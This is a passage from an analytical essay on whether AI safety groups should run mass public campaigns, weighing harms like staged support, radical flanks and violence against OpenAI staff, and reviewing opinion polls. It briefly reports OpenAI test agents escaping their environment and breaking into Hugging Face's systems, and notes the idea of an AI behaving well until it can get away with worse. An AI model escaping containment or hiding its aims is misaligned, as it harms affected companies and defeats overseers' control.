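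He concludes that advisers must earn officials' trust before a crisis, so that someone credible is there to interpret it. Da Rui and Fournes make almost the same argument for building a public movement in advance. But this trust can be lost quickly when leaders change. ControlAI had briefed the British prime minister's office by May 2026, and by the end of July Britain had a new prime minister.

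## The case that mass campaigning does harm

An adviser can spend years earning an official's trust and then lose it because of something an unrelated activist says on television. Leicht was worried about this when he argued against a popular movement in September 2025, two weeks before MIRI's book came out. He thought a movement that donors had paid to build would make existing public support look staged, discredit the experts, and end up fighting for the wrong policies. Other critics fear that campaigns will make AI safety a partisan issue, damage the field's credibility with failed predictions, draw more people into building AI, or lead someone to violence. The evidence is much stronger for some of these harms than for others, and private advocacy can cause some of them too.

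### Support that looks staged

In the summer of 2025, 99 US senators voted to strike a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. Leicht credits voters on the populist right, whose opposition reached the Senate through Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn. Senators believed this opposition was genuine. He argues that if safety groups had spent the previous year building a movement on the right, supporters of the moratorium could have traced voters' phone calls to donors and told senators to ignore the calls.

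His argument depends on how politicians read public pressure. A senator who hears from 5,000 angry people treats them as a sample of a much larger number who feel the same way but haven't called, and that larger number matters more to her than the 5,000 votes. If an organiser recruited the 5,000 and told them who to call, their calls are weak evidence of what anyone else thinks. Once she learns of the recruiting, she may also discount the people who called of their own accord.

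Leicht reports that senior officials in the Trump administration already watch where AI safety money comes from and readily dismiss advice they can link to the field's major funders. Such links are easy to find. For example, the Future of Life Institute is PauseAI's largest single funder, according to Goldman's Fortune article *Pause AI and Stop AI* (2026). But Leicht names no legislator who changed position after learning who had paid for a campaign. PauseAI also joined the fight against the moratorium, and the moratorium still failed. Leicht replies that PauseAI's contribution was tiny next to Bannon's. That may well be true, but the episode is then weak evidence about what a larger organised campaign would have done.

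He would prefer a mix of narrow groups, each speaking for people with a particular stake in AI, such as artists worried about copyright. His model is Encode, a youth advocacy group that made progress by backing legislation against child sexual abuse material. Part of the appeal is that the public would not think of these as AI safety groups, so a scandal in one would do less damage to the rest. But this approach seems to invite the accusation he wants to avoid. If a reporter discovered that a donor worried about extinction had paid for an artists' copyright campaign, it would look more staged than a donation to PauseAI, whose aim is in its name.

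### Losing control of the demands

Movements stay united around simple demands, and Leicht thinks AI changes too fast for simple demands to stay useful. If campaigners had spent 2023 rallying people behind a limit of 10^25 operations on the total computation used to train a model, they would have built support for a rule he considers basically unworkable today. Expert advocates can drop an outdated proposal in a week, but supporters who have marched for it may feel betrayed.

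Road safety campaigners could count deaths, so as they moved from seat belts to car design to speed limits, they could show at each step that they were still pursuing the same goal. Nobody can count reductions in the risk of extinction, so campaigners might see a victory if an AI company stopped releasing its best models and used them only internally, although the change could make the danger worse.

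Leicht cites the campaign for Britain to leave the European Union as one that united people with very different motives behind one demand but couldn't carry them over to another issue. One reader disagreed, pointing out that much of the same coalition regrouped within a decade under the same leader, who told them that elites had thwarted Brexit. A movement can apparently survive a change of demands if it has someone to blame, but people who want careful policy would not find that reassuring.

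Some demands also last longer than others. A ban on superintelligence means roughly what it meant in 2023, while a pause at the level of GPT-4 does not. Lawmakers would still have to write a technical threshold into the ban and revise it, but supporters wouldn't need a new slogan with each revision.

The supporters a campaign attracts may change its message. Minh Nguyen, a former climate activist who moved to AI safety in 2021, told Transformer that an alliance with broader anti-AI groups would be "overwhelmed by passionate people" who badly misunderstood the problem. He gave data centres' water use as an example of something the two sides can't agree on. The podcast host John Sherman, however, wants to "run full speed ahead" towards anyone worried about their children or data centres. He calls these worries side roads to the same destination.

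Alex McCoy, who works on building a left-wing coalition at the advocacy group Humans First, told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI one way or another, and that the organised constituencies that show up will shape the result. If he is right, a movement with crude demands will exist whatever the safety groups do, and their only choice is whether to join it. Leicht's argument is stronger against founding a movement than against joining one.

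### The radical flank effect

The radical flank effect is the help or harm that a movement's extreme members do to its moderate ones. For example, one group might ask a minister for a licensing law while another blocks the doors of an AI company and demands that it close for good. The minister might have considered licensing extreme, but can now present it as a compromise. Newspapers that cover the blockade also have to explain what it is about. But if the minister can't tell the two groups apart, the group asking for licensing may lose its next meeting.

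Cathy Rogers of Social Change Lab, which studies protest movements, told Transformer that the effect can be helpful or harmful, and that violence in particular can tarnish a whole movement. Her organisation has studied Insulate Britain, whose members blocked major roads in 2021 to demand better-insulated homes. The public disliked the tactics, and the group said its direct action had failed. But Social Change Lab credits it with drawing much more attention to home insulation, after which more moderate groups made progress and policy changed. However, gas prices were rising steeply in the same months, which would have made people think about insulation anyway.

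Leicht accepts that much research finds that radicals help moderates, provided people see the moderates as clearly distinct. He doubts that AI safety groups can meet this condition, because few outsiders can tell the groups apart and because policy organisations and protest groups often share donors. He points out that the field's reputation already suffered from the downfall of Sam Bankman-Fried, a cryptocurrency executive who had donated to it, and that this episode received less attention than a visible protest movement would need.

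A voter who glances at a headline containing both PauseAI and Stop AI probably won't realise that they are separate groups, though a journalist who looks into them can easily establish this. Both founders of Stop AI had been involved in PauseAI, and one of them organised a protest outside OpenAI with PauseAI US in February 2024. Holly Elmore of PauseAI US later threw them both out for wanting to break the law. PauseAI US now makes volunteers sign a commitment to nonviolence, turns away placards that show blood, and assigns somebody at each protest to keep the pavement clear.

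The Center for AI Safety had a similar problem with one of its own staff. Transformer reports that the Center hired Sherman as director of public engagement and parted with him a little over two weeks later, after clips surfaced of him telling podcast listeners that the "proper reaction" to the AI race was to "burn them down", meaning the labs. Sherman said he regretted the words and had meant that people would reasonably want the companies shut down.

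### Threats and violence

On 21 November 2025, OpenAI told its San Francisco staff to stay inside their offices. According to an internal message quoted in WIRED's *OpenAI locks down San Francisco offices*, a man from Stop AI had "expressed interest in causing physical harm to OpenAI employees". Callers told police that the man, Stop AI co-founder Sam Kirchner, had threatened to murder people at several OpenAI offices. OpenAI's security team saw no sign of an active threat, and no attack followed.

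Stop AI alleged in a statement that Kirchner had assaulted a member who refused him access to the group's money, and that he had renounced nonviolence. The group expelled him and alerted the police and the AI companies. He then disappeared and was still missing in April 2026. These accounts come from callers and former colleagues, not from court findings.

Early on 10 April 2026, somebody threw a petrol bomb at the home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, setting an outside gate alight but injuring nobody. Police arrested Daniel Moreno-Gama, a 20-year-old from Texas, at OpenAI's headquarters. According to the Associated Press's *Man accused in Molotov cocktail attack of OpenAI CEO's home* (2026), California prosecutors charged him with attempted arson and two counts of attempted murder, one for Altman and one for a security guard.

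Federal prosecutors added explosives and firearm charges. They allege that he travelled to San Francisco to kill Altman and was carrying a document that called for killing AI executives and investors (U.S. Attorney's Office, *Texas Man Faces Multiple Federal Charges Related To Attack On AI Company*, 2026). The document also discussed "our impending extinction", according to the federal complaint.

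Moreno-Gama pleaded not guilty to the state charges, Maxwell reported in June in *Police Search For Potential Co-Conspirator In OpenAI Firebomb Attack* (2026). In July his lawyer said he had been suffering from acute psychosis at the time of the attack, and a judge set a preliminary hearing for 19 August, according to ABC7 San Francisco's *Man accused of throwing Molotov cocktail at OpenAI CEO's SF home* (2026). The claims about what he did, why he did it and his mental state therefore remained allegations.

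His known links to campaign groups are slight. He joined PauseAI's public Discord server about two years before the attack and posted 34 messages. PauseAI's *Statement on the attack on Sam Altman's residence* (2026) says that none contained an explicit call to violence, that moderators warned him about one ambiguous message, and that he held no role and attended no events. According to Stop AI, he joined its online forum, asked whether speaking about violence would get him banned, and stopped posting after being told firmly that it would.

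Both groups have an obvious interest in playing down the connection, but neither is accused of anything in either set of charges. Police were also trying to identify a woman they considered a possible co-conspirator, who had phoned his hotel to ask for a late checkout. Maxwell reports no tie between her and any campaign.

A campaign could still contribute to an attack without taking part in it. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has followed both groups for years, told Goldman that apocalyptic talk can radicalise "young, anxious followers" even when nobody mentions violence. Someone who believes that a company is about to kill everyone may decide that hurting its chief executive is the lesser evil. KRDO, a Colorado broadcaster, reports that Moreno-Gama had talked with the hosts of an AI podcast about "Luigi-ing tech CEOs", a reference to Luigi Mangione, who is accused of killing a health-insurance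 executive.

Mauro Lubrano, who studies anti-technology extremism at the University of Bath, told Goldman, however, that he thinks it would be wrong to blame violence on the mere existence of groups that want regulation or a pause, and that ignoring people's concerns can itself lead to extremism. He said the Luddites, nineteenth-century English textile workers, turned to violence after nobody listened to their complaints about the machines.

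Transformer adds that decades of warnings about climate catastrophe have not led to the attacks on oil executives that one would expect if such messages reliably radicalised people. This suggests that the risk per listener is very small, but it can't show that the risk is zero. A message that reaches tens of millions of people will reach some who are in a mental health crisis.

PauseAI argues that without organised, peaceful movements, desperate individuals would act alone. Moreno-Gama is an awkward example for both this claim and Weiss-Blatt's. He was on PauseAI's server for two years, and in December 2025 he wrote there, "We are close to midnight, it's time to actually act." He had a peaceful outlet available, but he never took part in any of the group's organised work.

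Some Silicon Valley figures immediately accused AI's critics of inspiring political violence, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Attempted firebombing has tech titans worried about AI backlash* (2026). Altman wrote that fear about AI was justified but asked people to "de-escalate the rhetoric and tactics". PauseAI, Stop AI and the Future of Life Institute condemned the attack. The institute's head called it "despicable and utterly indefensible" in *FLI CEO's statement on the attack against Sam Altman's home* (2026).

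Many people outside the field were delighted. Transformer found Instagram users joking under their own names about contributing to the suspect's bail. Such commenters are self-selected, so their comments are weak evidence of what the wider public thinks. There seems to be no survey comparing opinion of the safety groups before and after the attack, so the belief that it damaged the movement is plausible but still a guess. One of Stop AI's leaders told Goldman that some members were worried about being associated with the attack, which is at least a small measurable harm to a group that depends on volunteers.

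### Party politics

In the US Senate, most bills have needed 60 of 100 votes to overcome a filibuster, and neither party has held 60 seats since early 2010. A cause supported by every Democrat but no Republicans will therefore usually fail. Felix De Simone of PauseAI US told Transformer that climate change had become polarised in this way and that his movement must avoid the same outcome "at all costs".

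*The current AI strategic landscape*, written by a long-time campaigner for economic equality and lower emissions, finds that the sides on AI already resemble those in the climate dispute, with the public and experts facing companies and the government. The author thinks AI is "almost inevitably" becoming a left-right issue, and looks for ways to interest right-wingers but does not want to pretend to be conservative.

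A mass movement adds to the danger because it recruits people who already attend meetings and protests. *AI safety needs a different kind of movement* urges advocates to go to churches, unions and town halls, and to work with movements such as No Kings, the protests against President Trump. Such protests would be a good place to find volunteers, but recruiting there would give a Republican senator an easy reason to ignore what those volunteers said.

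Private advocacy can polarise an issue too, and some people in the field believe it already has. In their account, advocates took technocratic proposals to the officials then in power, who were Democrats. President Biden put some of the ideas into his 2023 executive order, and many Republicans then opposed a cause on which they had held no strong view. An executive order needs no votes from the other party, so nobody had to find a Republican who would defend it. Other advocates think Republicans were reacting to Biden and to regulation in general, and are only weakly opposed to AI safety itself.

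The defeat of the moratorium supports the more hopeful reading, since a Republican senator and a prominent Trump ally led the resistance to it. Polarisation is a good reason for campaigners to insist on sponsors and allies from both parties, but not for preferring private work, which may have produced the first partisan split while hardly any of the public was paying attention.

### Predictions that fail

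Suppose a forecaster correctly estimates a 10% chance of an AI catastrophe within ten years. Nine times out of ten, the decade will pass without one and the forecaster will look foolish. Politicians who took the warning seriously would remember the embarrassment, and people who have heard one apparent false alarm may ignore the next, which could come just as the danger is becoming acute.

The problem is worse for campaigns, because headlines and short videos tend to give a prediction's date without its probability. Companies have trained far more powerful systems since the 2023 pause letter, and humanity has survived. An opponent in a television debate can present this as a failed prediction, even though the letter never predicted extinction by now.

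In 2023, many people who worried about false alarms thought a decade of slow progress was possible. AI has since advanced so quickly that it would be hard to accuse the signatories of raising a false alarm. But people may still conclude from several years of useful products that AI is both powerful and safe. Campaigners can reduce this danger by saying openly that nobody knows when superintelligence will arrive, and that governments need to prepare early because preparation takes time. This message is accurate, but it makes campaign videos much less exciting.

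### Warnings that attract builders

Warning people that superintelligence could end the world also tells them that it is possible and enormously powerful, and some of them will want to build it. *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers* (Landau-Taylor, 2025) argues that activists who wanted to slow AI have only accelerated it so far and are on track to do so again.

The clearest example is Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought extinction risk to a wide readership. Transformer reports that it was part of the motivation for founding OpenAI. Daniel Filan, an AI safety researcher, has compared the situation to people deeply worried about climate change founding the three biggest oil companies.

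This is the best-supported of the harms, but it happened mostly through elites. It depended on a few readers with the money or skill to start a company, who could have heard the same ideas as easily at a private dinner as from a bestseller. Someone who learns about superintelligence from YouTube in 2026 is very unlikely to found a rival to OpenAI, and existing companies already know what they are building.

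Governments are a more serious worry. An official who hears that superintelligence would be as important as nuclear weapons might decide to prevent it, or that their country must have it first. The risk of the second decision is at least as great after a confidential national security briefing as after a public campaign, and perhaps greater, since the public wouldn't be there to object.

### The charge of repeating company marketing

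Critics who think the extinction argument is mistaken hold that safety campaigns spread a false belief that is useful to the companies it supposedly threatens. Greenwood (2026), in *Why We Can't Let Enormous Weirdos Regulate AI*, imagines that governments had handled drones the way the United States handles AI. They would have paid enthusiasts to study the threat from superintelligent dogs that grow thumbs and learn to fly drones, instead of paying aviation engineers to stop drones hitting aeroplanes, while drones fell on people's heads.

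Greenwood argues that safety researchers and company staff read the same books and go to the same parties, so the researchers are badly placed to keep the companies in check. Greenwood also argues that companies describe their products as potentially deadly to gain "more organized regulatory power". In the drone story, the manufacturers propose a cartel to save humanity from the dogs, and the enthusiasts supervise it.

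*Hugging Face and the pitfalls of AI narratives* (Higgins, 2026) makes a similar criticism of reporting on the July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems. Higgins argues that OpenAI had failed to restrict the agents properly, and that people who described them as rogue were repeating "AI company ad copy". Describing the agents this way makes a company's mistake sound like evidence of its product's power, and gives the industry more influence over how the public and policymakers think about AI.

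Campaigners are vulnerable to this because much of their most striking material, including the blackmail experiment behind Drew Spartz's most popular video, comes from the companies' own research. But the agents could be both badly restricted and dangerous. People who fear loss of control expect hurried companies to restrict their systems badly, and the agents did get into a real company's computers.

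*Doctorow's reverse centaur belongs inside AI safety* replies to the writer Cory Doctorow that a claim can be both profitable and true. It accepts much of his case about financial misconduct in the industry but disagrees that catastrophic risk is a marketing ploy. A company's motive is a reason to check its claims with someone else, and many of the people who signed the 2023 statement on extinction had nothing to sell.

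Whether the warnings help the companies depends largely on what the campaign demands. An expensive licensing system could suit large companies, because they can afford lawyers that small rivals can't. It is much harder to see how OpenAI would profit from a worldwide ban on the product it is trying to build. Greenwood's criticism therefore applies more to vague messages about danger, which leave the companies free to propose the remedy, than to the demands of PauseAI or ControlAI.

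### The cost of staying quiet

Keeping quiet also does harm, but this is harder to notice because nobody is blamed for it. Alfour recalls people warning ControlAI about the "downside risks" of speaking openly about extinction and telling it to focus on current issues. The warnings were evidently wrong about the British lawmakers who signed ControlAI's statement. But those lawmakers heard the argument mainly in private briefings, so their support doesn't show that a mass campaign would be harmless.

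Silence from safety groups also wouldn't stop others from talking about the subject. Transformer argues that years of working behind closed doors left a vacuum, which industry lobbyists, populist politicians and radicalised individuals are now filling. A survey of 17 prominent AI safety experts around 2024 found that they considered insularity one of the field's biggest mistakes. Even Leicht concedes a "huge epistemic gap" between the small community that believes it is on the inside and everyone else, and says he has no solution.

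A group can stay quiet now and still decide to campaign next year, but it can't easily undo notoriety. This favours caution if there is plenty of time. If superintelligence may be only a few years away, a year's delay could be harder to undo than notoriety.

Whether a campaign does more harm than good also depends on what private work would have achieved without it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that private work alone has a 30% chance of producing a good testing law and a 1% chance of producing a halt, and that a clumsy campaign changes these chances to 15% and 3%. If the testing law would cut the risk of catastrophe by 10 percentage points and the halt would cut it by 40, private work alone reduces the risk by 3.4 points on average, and the campaign lowers that reduction to 2.7. If the testing law would cut the risk by only 2 points, private work alone reduces it by 1 point on average,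 and the campaign raises that reduction to 1.5. Someone who expects little from testing could therefore accept everything Leicht says about the damage to experts and still want the campaign.

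## What the public knows, fears and gives priority to

Campaigners and those sceptical of campaigning usually cite different opinion polls. A campaigner can point out that 64% of American adults said in September 2026 that AI was developing too quickly. A sceptic can answer that after the November midterm elections, about 1% of voters told a pollster that AI had driven their vote. Both can be right, because the first figure measures concern and the second measures salience, or how much priority voters give the issue. People can also worry about AI without having heard why some expect it to cause extinction.

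### Awareness

The best survey series on awareness is in the Existential Risk Observatory's *34% of the US public is now aware of AI xrisk*. Since December 2022, the Observatory has asked Americans five times to list the three events most likely to cause human extinction within a century. It counts people as aware if they write "AI", "robots" or "computers", but not if they write only "technology". The question doesn't mention AI, so the survey measures how many people connect AI with extinction without prompting.

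Each survey had about 300 respondents, so chance could move the results by several percentage points. If a share p of n respondents give an answer, the 95% margin of error is 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n). For the change between two surveys, the margin is 1.96 × √(p₁(1 − p₁)/n₁ + p₂(1 − p₂)/n₂). A rise smaller than this margin could easily be due to chance.

| Survey | Named AI | Margin of error | Rise since previous survey | Margin of error on the rise |
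|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 7% | ±2.9 points | – | – |
| April 2023 | 12% | ±3.7 | 5 points | ±4.7 points |
| April 2024 | 15% | ±4.0 | 3 | ±5.5 |
| December 2025 | 24% | ±4.8 | 9 | ±6.3 |
| August 2026 | 34% | ±5.4 | 10 | ±7.2 |

The last two rises clearly exceed the margin, but the rise from 2023 to 2024 does not. The first rise is borderline because the percentages are rounded. If 22 people named AI in the first survey and 35 in the second, the percentages would still round to 7 and 12, but the rise would be only 4.3 points. The overall increase of 27 points is far too large to be due to chance.

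The Observatory also reports, more tentatively, that awareness is now rising faster. It rose by about 0.45 points a month between April 2024 and December 2025, and by 1.25 points a month after that. The margin of error on this 0.8-point difference is about 1.1 points, so the pace may not have changed.

None of these margins of error accounts for differences between the people who take part and the public. The Observatory recruits through Prolific, a website that pays people to answer surveys and whose users probably spend more time online than most Americans. That would affect the 34% more than the trend, provided the mix of users stayed about the same. The Observatory doesn't consider the 34% very meaningful by itself, partly because some respondents contradict themselves or don't take the questions seriously.

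In the summer of 2024, the research organisation Rethink Priorities put almost the same question to 1,452 British adults. After weighting the answers to match the adult population, it estimated that 9% of adults would name AI, compared with 58% for climate change, 42% for nuclear and similar weapons, and 25% for asteroids and other cosmic events. A year earlier, when the polling company YouGov gave people a list of possible causes, about 17% picked AI. Rethink Priorities suggests that people may find the idea plausible only once somebody mentions it, or may have already thought of it but feared looking silly.

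In an earlier American survey, Rethink Priorities asked directly how likely AI was to cause extinction by 2100. The most common answer was about 1%, but the median was about 15%. Many people give a fairly alarming number when asked for one, although most of them don't think of AI when they think about extinction. Nor does listing AI as a possible cause imply fear of it, since someone who lists it third, after nuclear war and climate change, may think all three very unlikely.

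### Concern and what people want done

*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a September poll of 2,140 American adults by AP-NORC, a polling partnership between the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's research centre NORC. In the poll, 64% said AI was developing too quickly and only 8% said too slowly. Among Democrats, 76% said too quickly, as did 54% of Republicans. About 8 in 10 adults thought that keeping AI under human control should be an extremely or very important priority for the government.

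British opinion looks similar. In *UK Compass*, a survey of British adults, 65% think AI is developing too fast, 69% are concerned about its future and 19% are excited. People outside the rich democracies are much more positive about AI. Policy Magazine's *Ipsos Global Survey* reports that three-quarters of people in the Middle East and Africa trust AI, compared with less than a third in North America and Western Europe. Campaigners for a worldwide ban would need support from governments whose citizens mostly see AI as a way to get better schools, banks and clinics.

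A phrase like "human control" can also cover very different wishes. A patient who wants a doctor to check a computer's diagnosis would agree with it, and so would someone who expects superintelligence to kill everyone. Respondents also give up nothing by agreeing. In the same AP-NORC poll, about 8 in 10 also wanted the government to make protecting workers a priority. A better test is to include a trade-off in the question, as Quinnipiac University did in a September poll of 1,202 adults. According to EconoTimes' *Costs and Health Care Lead Voter Concerns Before U.S. Midterms* (2026), 86% supported independent safety standards even if these slowed development.

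Loss of control is seldom people's main worry about AI. JUST Capital, a nonprofit that polls Americans about companies, asked supporters of a pause in AI development which concern they most wanted addressed. The largest group, 21%, chose data privacy and security. Another 20% chose an option that combined safety, losing control and AI causing harm, so fewer than 20% may have had loss of control in mind. Travis M. ranked 16 worries in *What's scaring people about AI?* and found misinformation, scams and authoritarian control well ahead of the rest. According to ITPro's *British public deeply fearful of AI*, 57% of the British public expect widespread unemployment.

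Most of these people would probably welcome more regulation of some kind. In early 2026, well before the summer's incidents, the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *AI Topline* (2026) found that 65% of Americans thought the government had done too little to regulate AI, including 77% of Democrats and 53% of Republicans. But a law against scams or deepfakes might satisfy many of them.

Voters haven't yet settled on which party they trust to deal with AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 23% trusted the Democrats more on the issue, 21% trusted the Republicans more, and 39% trusted neither. This is good news for campaigners who fear polarisation, but it also means that neither party has much of a reputation on AI to lose.

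### The reported fall in concern

Campaigners who want to talk less about extinction often say the Seismic Foundation found that public concern about loss of control fell from 67% to 36% in two years, which seems to contradict the rise in awareness. *On the Razor's Edge*, the foundation's July 2025 announcement of its main report, describes a single survey of more than 10,000 people in the United States and Europe. One survey cannot measure a two-year change, so the 67% presumably comes from an earlier poll. Comparing the two figures is a reliable way to measure a fall only if both polls asked similar people the same question and offered the same answers.

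Verasight's *People worry about losing human oversight of AI* (2025) shows how much a poll's headline figure can depend on which answers count as concern. Within weeks of Seismic's announcement, 31% of 1,509 American adults said they were extremely concerned about losing human oversight of AI, 27% were very concerned, and 27% were somewhat concerned. A pollster could therefore accurately report that 31%, 58% or 85% were concerned. A drop from 67% to 36% is well within that range.

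The fall in worry could still be real, even if awareness rose. Suppose that in 2023, 12 people in 100 would have named AI as a likely cause of extinction without prompting, and 67 would have said they were worried about losing control of it if a pollster asked. Two years later, 24 would name it but only 36 would say they were worried, and those 36 could include all 24. The specific idea would have spread, while many people who once agreed with a vague worry would have grown used to chatbots and stopped agreeing. Campaigners would have lost their majority, though those who need only a committed minority could still be fairly pleased.

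The two-year fall also covered several countries, while the Observatory's rise from 24% to 34% was in one. If the fall ended by July 2025, it was over before that rise.

### Salience before and after the midterms

AI ranked low before the election no matter how pollsters asked. In April 2026, senior congressional staff picked the three issues they expected to matter most to voters. Only 6% included AI or data centres, while 93% included inflation and the cost of living, according to Punchbowl News' *The Canvass Capitol Hill* (2026). Staff who don't expect AI to be among voters' top issues have little reason to put it high on a senator's weekly agenda.

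In AP-NORC's poll of 8–12 October, 35% of respondents named AI among the most important issues in their vote, far behind the economy at 85%, the cost of living at 84%, health care at 69% and the war with Iran at 64%. Respondents could name several issues, so the 35% is weaker evidence of AI's priority than it would be if they had to choose one. *Voters want the next Congress to focus on costs and Iran* (Sanders and Catalini, 2026) reports that about 4 in 10 voters told AP-NORC they wanted new laws on AI to be a high priority for the next Congress, roughly as many as wanted an investigation of the Trump administration.

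Voters give AI less priority than health care, even though they hear more about AI. In June, Narrative Strategies (2026) asked 1,033 registered voters how much they had recently seen, read or heard about various subjects. For AI, 48% said "a lot", compared with 36% for health care costs. Yet when asked about the issues in their vote, about twice as many named health care as AI. This should discourage campaigners who mainly seek more coverage.

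Polls taken after the 2026 elections seem inconsistent. Brent Buchanan, who runs the Republican polling firm Cygnal, said AI was "literally the bottom option at one percent" among the things that drove people's votes (Mills, 2026, *AI barely drove votes. Voters still wanted a crackdown*). But CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports exit polls in which data centres were a major factor for over half of voters. The side opposed to building data centres also won 40 of 41 local ballot contests about them.

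Much of the gap comes from the form of the question. A voter can name five major factors but only one main reason. PBS News' *AP Voter Poll* (2026) found that about 4 in 10 voters called the economy the most important issue facing the country and about 3 in 10 chose democracy, leaving roughly 3 in 10 for everything else. The ballot contests measured something different, because voters could oppose a data centre without giving up a candidate they liked. These contests also took place only where someone had got the question onto the ballot.

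The CBS exit polls show that voters can have a preference without giving it priority. Most Republicans didn't want a data centre in their area, but they still voted mainly for Republican candidates. A Republican congressman who supported data centres would have lost few of their votes. Chow (2026), in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*, concludes that anger over data centres helped the Democrats, who won control of Congress. Both findings could be true if the anger swayed a few undecided voters in close races and hardly anyone else.

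Buchanan's 1% might matter in such a race too, if those voters all leaned the same way. But nobody knows how many of them were thinking about extinction, and the rest of the evidence suggests few were. The election therefore confirms for campaigners that the issue lacks salience, but gives little sign of how to raise it.

### What moved opinion

The timing of the rise in awareness gives little support to the idea that campaigns contributed to it. Between April 2023 and April 2024, a year that included the *Statement on AI Risk* and Britain's AI Safety Summit, the Observatory's measure rose by 3 points, which could be chance. The survey was too small to rule out a true rise of about 8 points, so this is only weak evidence against the campaigns having had an effect. Awareness rose more in the previous four months, when millions of people first tried ChatGPT, but the open letter calling for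 a pause also came out in that period.

The Observatory guesses that the latest rise came from faster progress in AI and a "rogue AI summer" that drew heavy media attention. This explanation is worth taking seriously because the Observatory exists to raise awareness and had every reason to credit campaigns instead. Campaigners may still have contributed, since reporters covering the summer's events needed someone to explain them, and campaigners had spent years making themselves available.

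Everyday experience with AI seems to have soured people on it without giving them any particular theory of the danger. Gallup (2026) found that 47% of adults under 30 thought AI did more harm than good, up from 36% in 2025 and 27% in 2024. Familiarity with AI rose in every age group over the same period. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) likewise reports that Americans were using AI more and liking it less. Greater use may not have caused the change in opinion, and young people might be reacting to a bad job market. But using AI has clearly not reassured them, which should comfort anyone who shared Holly Elmore's worry that people would come to like AI too much to pause it.

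Opinion on data centres changed fastest. In Emerson College Polling's *Opposition to data centers growing* (2026), opposition rose from 42% in December 2025 to 63% in July 2026. This rise of about 3 points a month was more than twice the recent pace of the Observatory's awareness measure. The extinction campaigns had little to do with the rise, and ControlAI had refused to join the opposition to data centres. People who live near the buildings complain about noise, water and higher electricity bills, and they can go to a council meeting and try to stop one.

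Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026) argues that opposition to data centres also expresses wider fears about AI, such as losing jobs or having no say in how technology changes people's lives. Emerson's figures partly fit this. 79% of people with postgraduate degrees opposed data centres, compared with 37% of those whose education ended at high school, even though higher electricity bills presumably hurt the second group more. But graduates also lean towards the Democrats, whose candidates made data centres an issue, so party loyalty may explain part of the difference.

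### The Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped their test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. This attack on a real company was close to what people who fear loss of control had been predicting, and it is the strongest candidate so far for a warning shot.

How the public reacted to the incident is hard to tell. The best evidence that people noticed it is the 10-point rise in the Observatory's August survey, which came soon afterwards. But the previous survey was eight months earlier, and in between, Anthropic had withheld its Mythos model from general release and creators with enormous audiences had joined campaigns. Any of these events could have contributed to the rise.

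The other polls don't settle whether the incident changed public opinion. Most Americans already wanted more regulation in February and March, so the incident can't have created that majority. In September, 64% told AP-NORC that AI was moving too fast, but there seems to be no comparable figure from just before July. Most of the shift Emerson recorded on data centres came in the months before the incident. In November, AI was still at the bottom of Buchanan's list. Many people may well have learned from the incident that AI systems can act against their makers' wishes, but it didn't turn AI into a voting issue within four months.

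Pollsters could measure the effect of the next incident much better by asking a few hundred people the same questions every week, whatever is in the news. They could then see whether answers jumped after the incident and how long the change lasted. This would cost a campaign group a small fraction of the price of a cinema advertisement.

### Would society respond anyway?

Matthew Barnett, an AI forecaster, argued in 2023 that many stories about AI risk assume, without much reason, that society will fail to respond to the danger. He expected AI to become one of the most visible things in the world. As companies put it to use, people would see it take jobs, cause accidents and occasionally behave alarmingly. Voters, journalists, companies and officials would all have their own reasons to respond, as they do to other dangerous technologies. Barnett saw Biden's executive order, then a few days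 old, as an early sign of this response. If a strong response is coming anyway, one more campaigner adds little, and people worried about AI should work on the problems society is likely to neglect.

Polls since then support the first half of this argument. People did notice AI, most of them want it slowed down, and they formed those views without hearing much about extinction. Events have given less support to the second half. The Trump administration revoked the executive order and rejected a slowdown, and the most energetic public response has been against data centres, which is a different concern from loss of control. Barnett can reply that AI is still far less visible than it will be. No one can observe how people would have responded without the campaigns, so the campaigns may have caused some of the response he predicted.

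Even if he is right that society will respond, the timing may matter a great deal. Suppose, using invented numbers, that the deadline for governments to act is equally likely to fall in any year from 2027 to 2036, and that they would act in 2031 without campaigns and in 2029 with them. The campaigns would then make the difference if the deadline fell in 2029 or 2030, a 20% chance. If they brought the response forward by only a month or two, the chance would be less than 2%. So the value of a campaign depends on how much time it gains, and the polls provide almost no evidence about that.

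Campaigners also reply that an incident persuades only people who are prepared to interpret it. The reactions to the Hugging Face incident are decent evidence for this. The maker of Joseph's Machines took it as a reason to join Team Human, while Higgins saw only a company's carelessness. Similarly, the officials Segerie met had worried about cyberattacks and little else in response to Mythos. Someone who has never heard of loss of control will understandably treat a break-in by AI agents as computer crime and ask for better security.

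This reply is a better argument for preparation than for mass campaigns. After an incident, most people learn what it meant from a fairly small number of journalists, scientists and politicians, and Segerie recommends preparing that group. A wider campaign would help if people distrust that group, or if they need to hear the argument from several sources before they believe it.

Barnett's argument and this reply both assume warning shots will come. That is likely if AI systems keep failing in clumsy and visible ways, as they did in 2026. It is less likely if a more capable system learns to behave well until it can get away with something worse, a possibility Karnofsky described in 2016. Incidents might then become rarer as the danger grew, and people who judged the risk by the news would probably conclude the problem was under control.

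## Which messages change minds

Campaigners disagree about whether to begin with extinction or with more familiar harms, such as layoffs or a child's attachment to a chatbot. Since 2023, several groups have run experiments relevant to this choice. Most recorded what people said shortly after reading or hearing a message, and very few checked whether any change lasted or led people to act.

### News stories and a lecture

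The Existential Risk Observatory published one of the earliest of these studies in March 2023. Barten's *Paper summary* describes how Alexia Georgiadis showed news items to American and Dutch participants and measured how their awareness of the risk changed. A rise immediately after a news item is hard to interpret, because people will probably list any danger they have just been shown. The study is now mainly of historical interest, because American awareness has risen so much since then.

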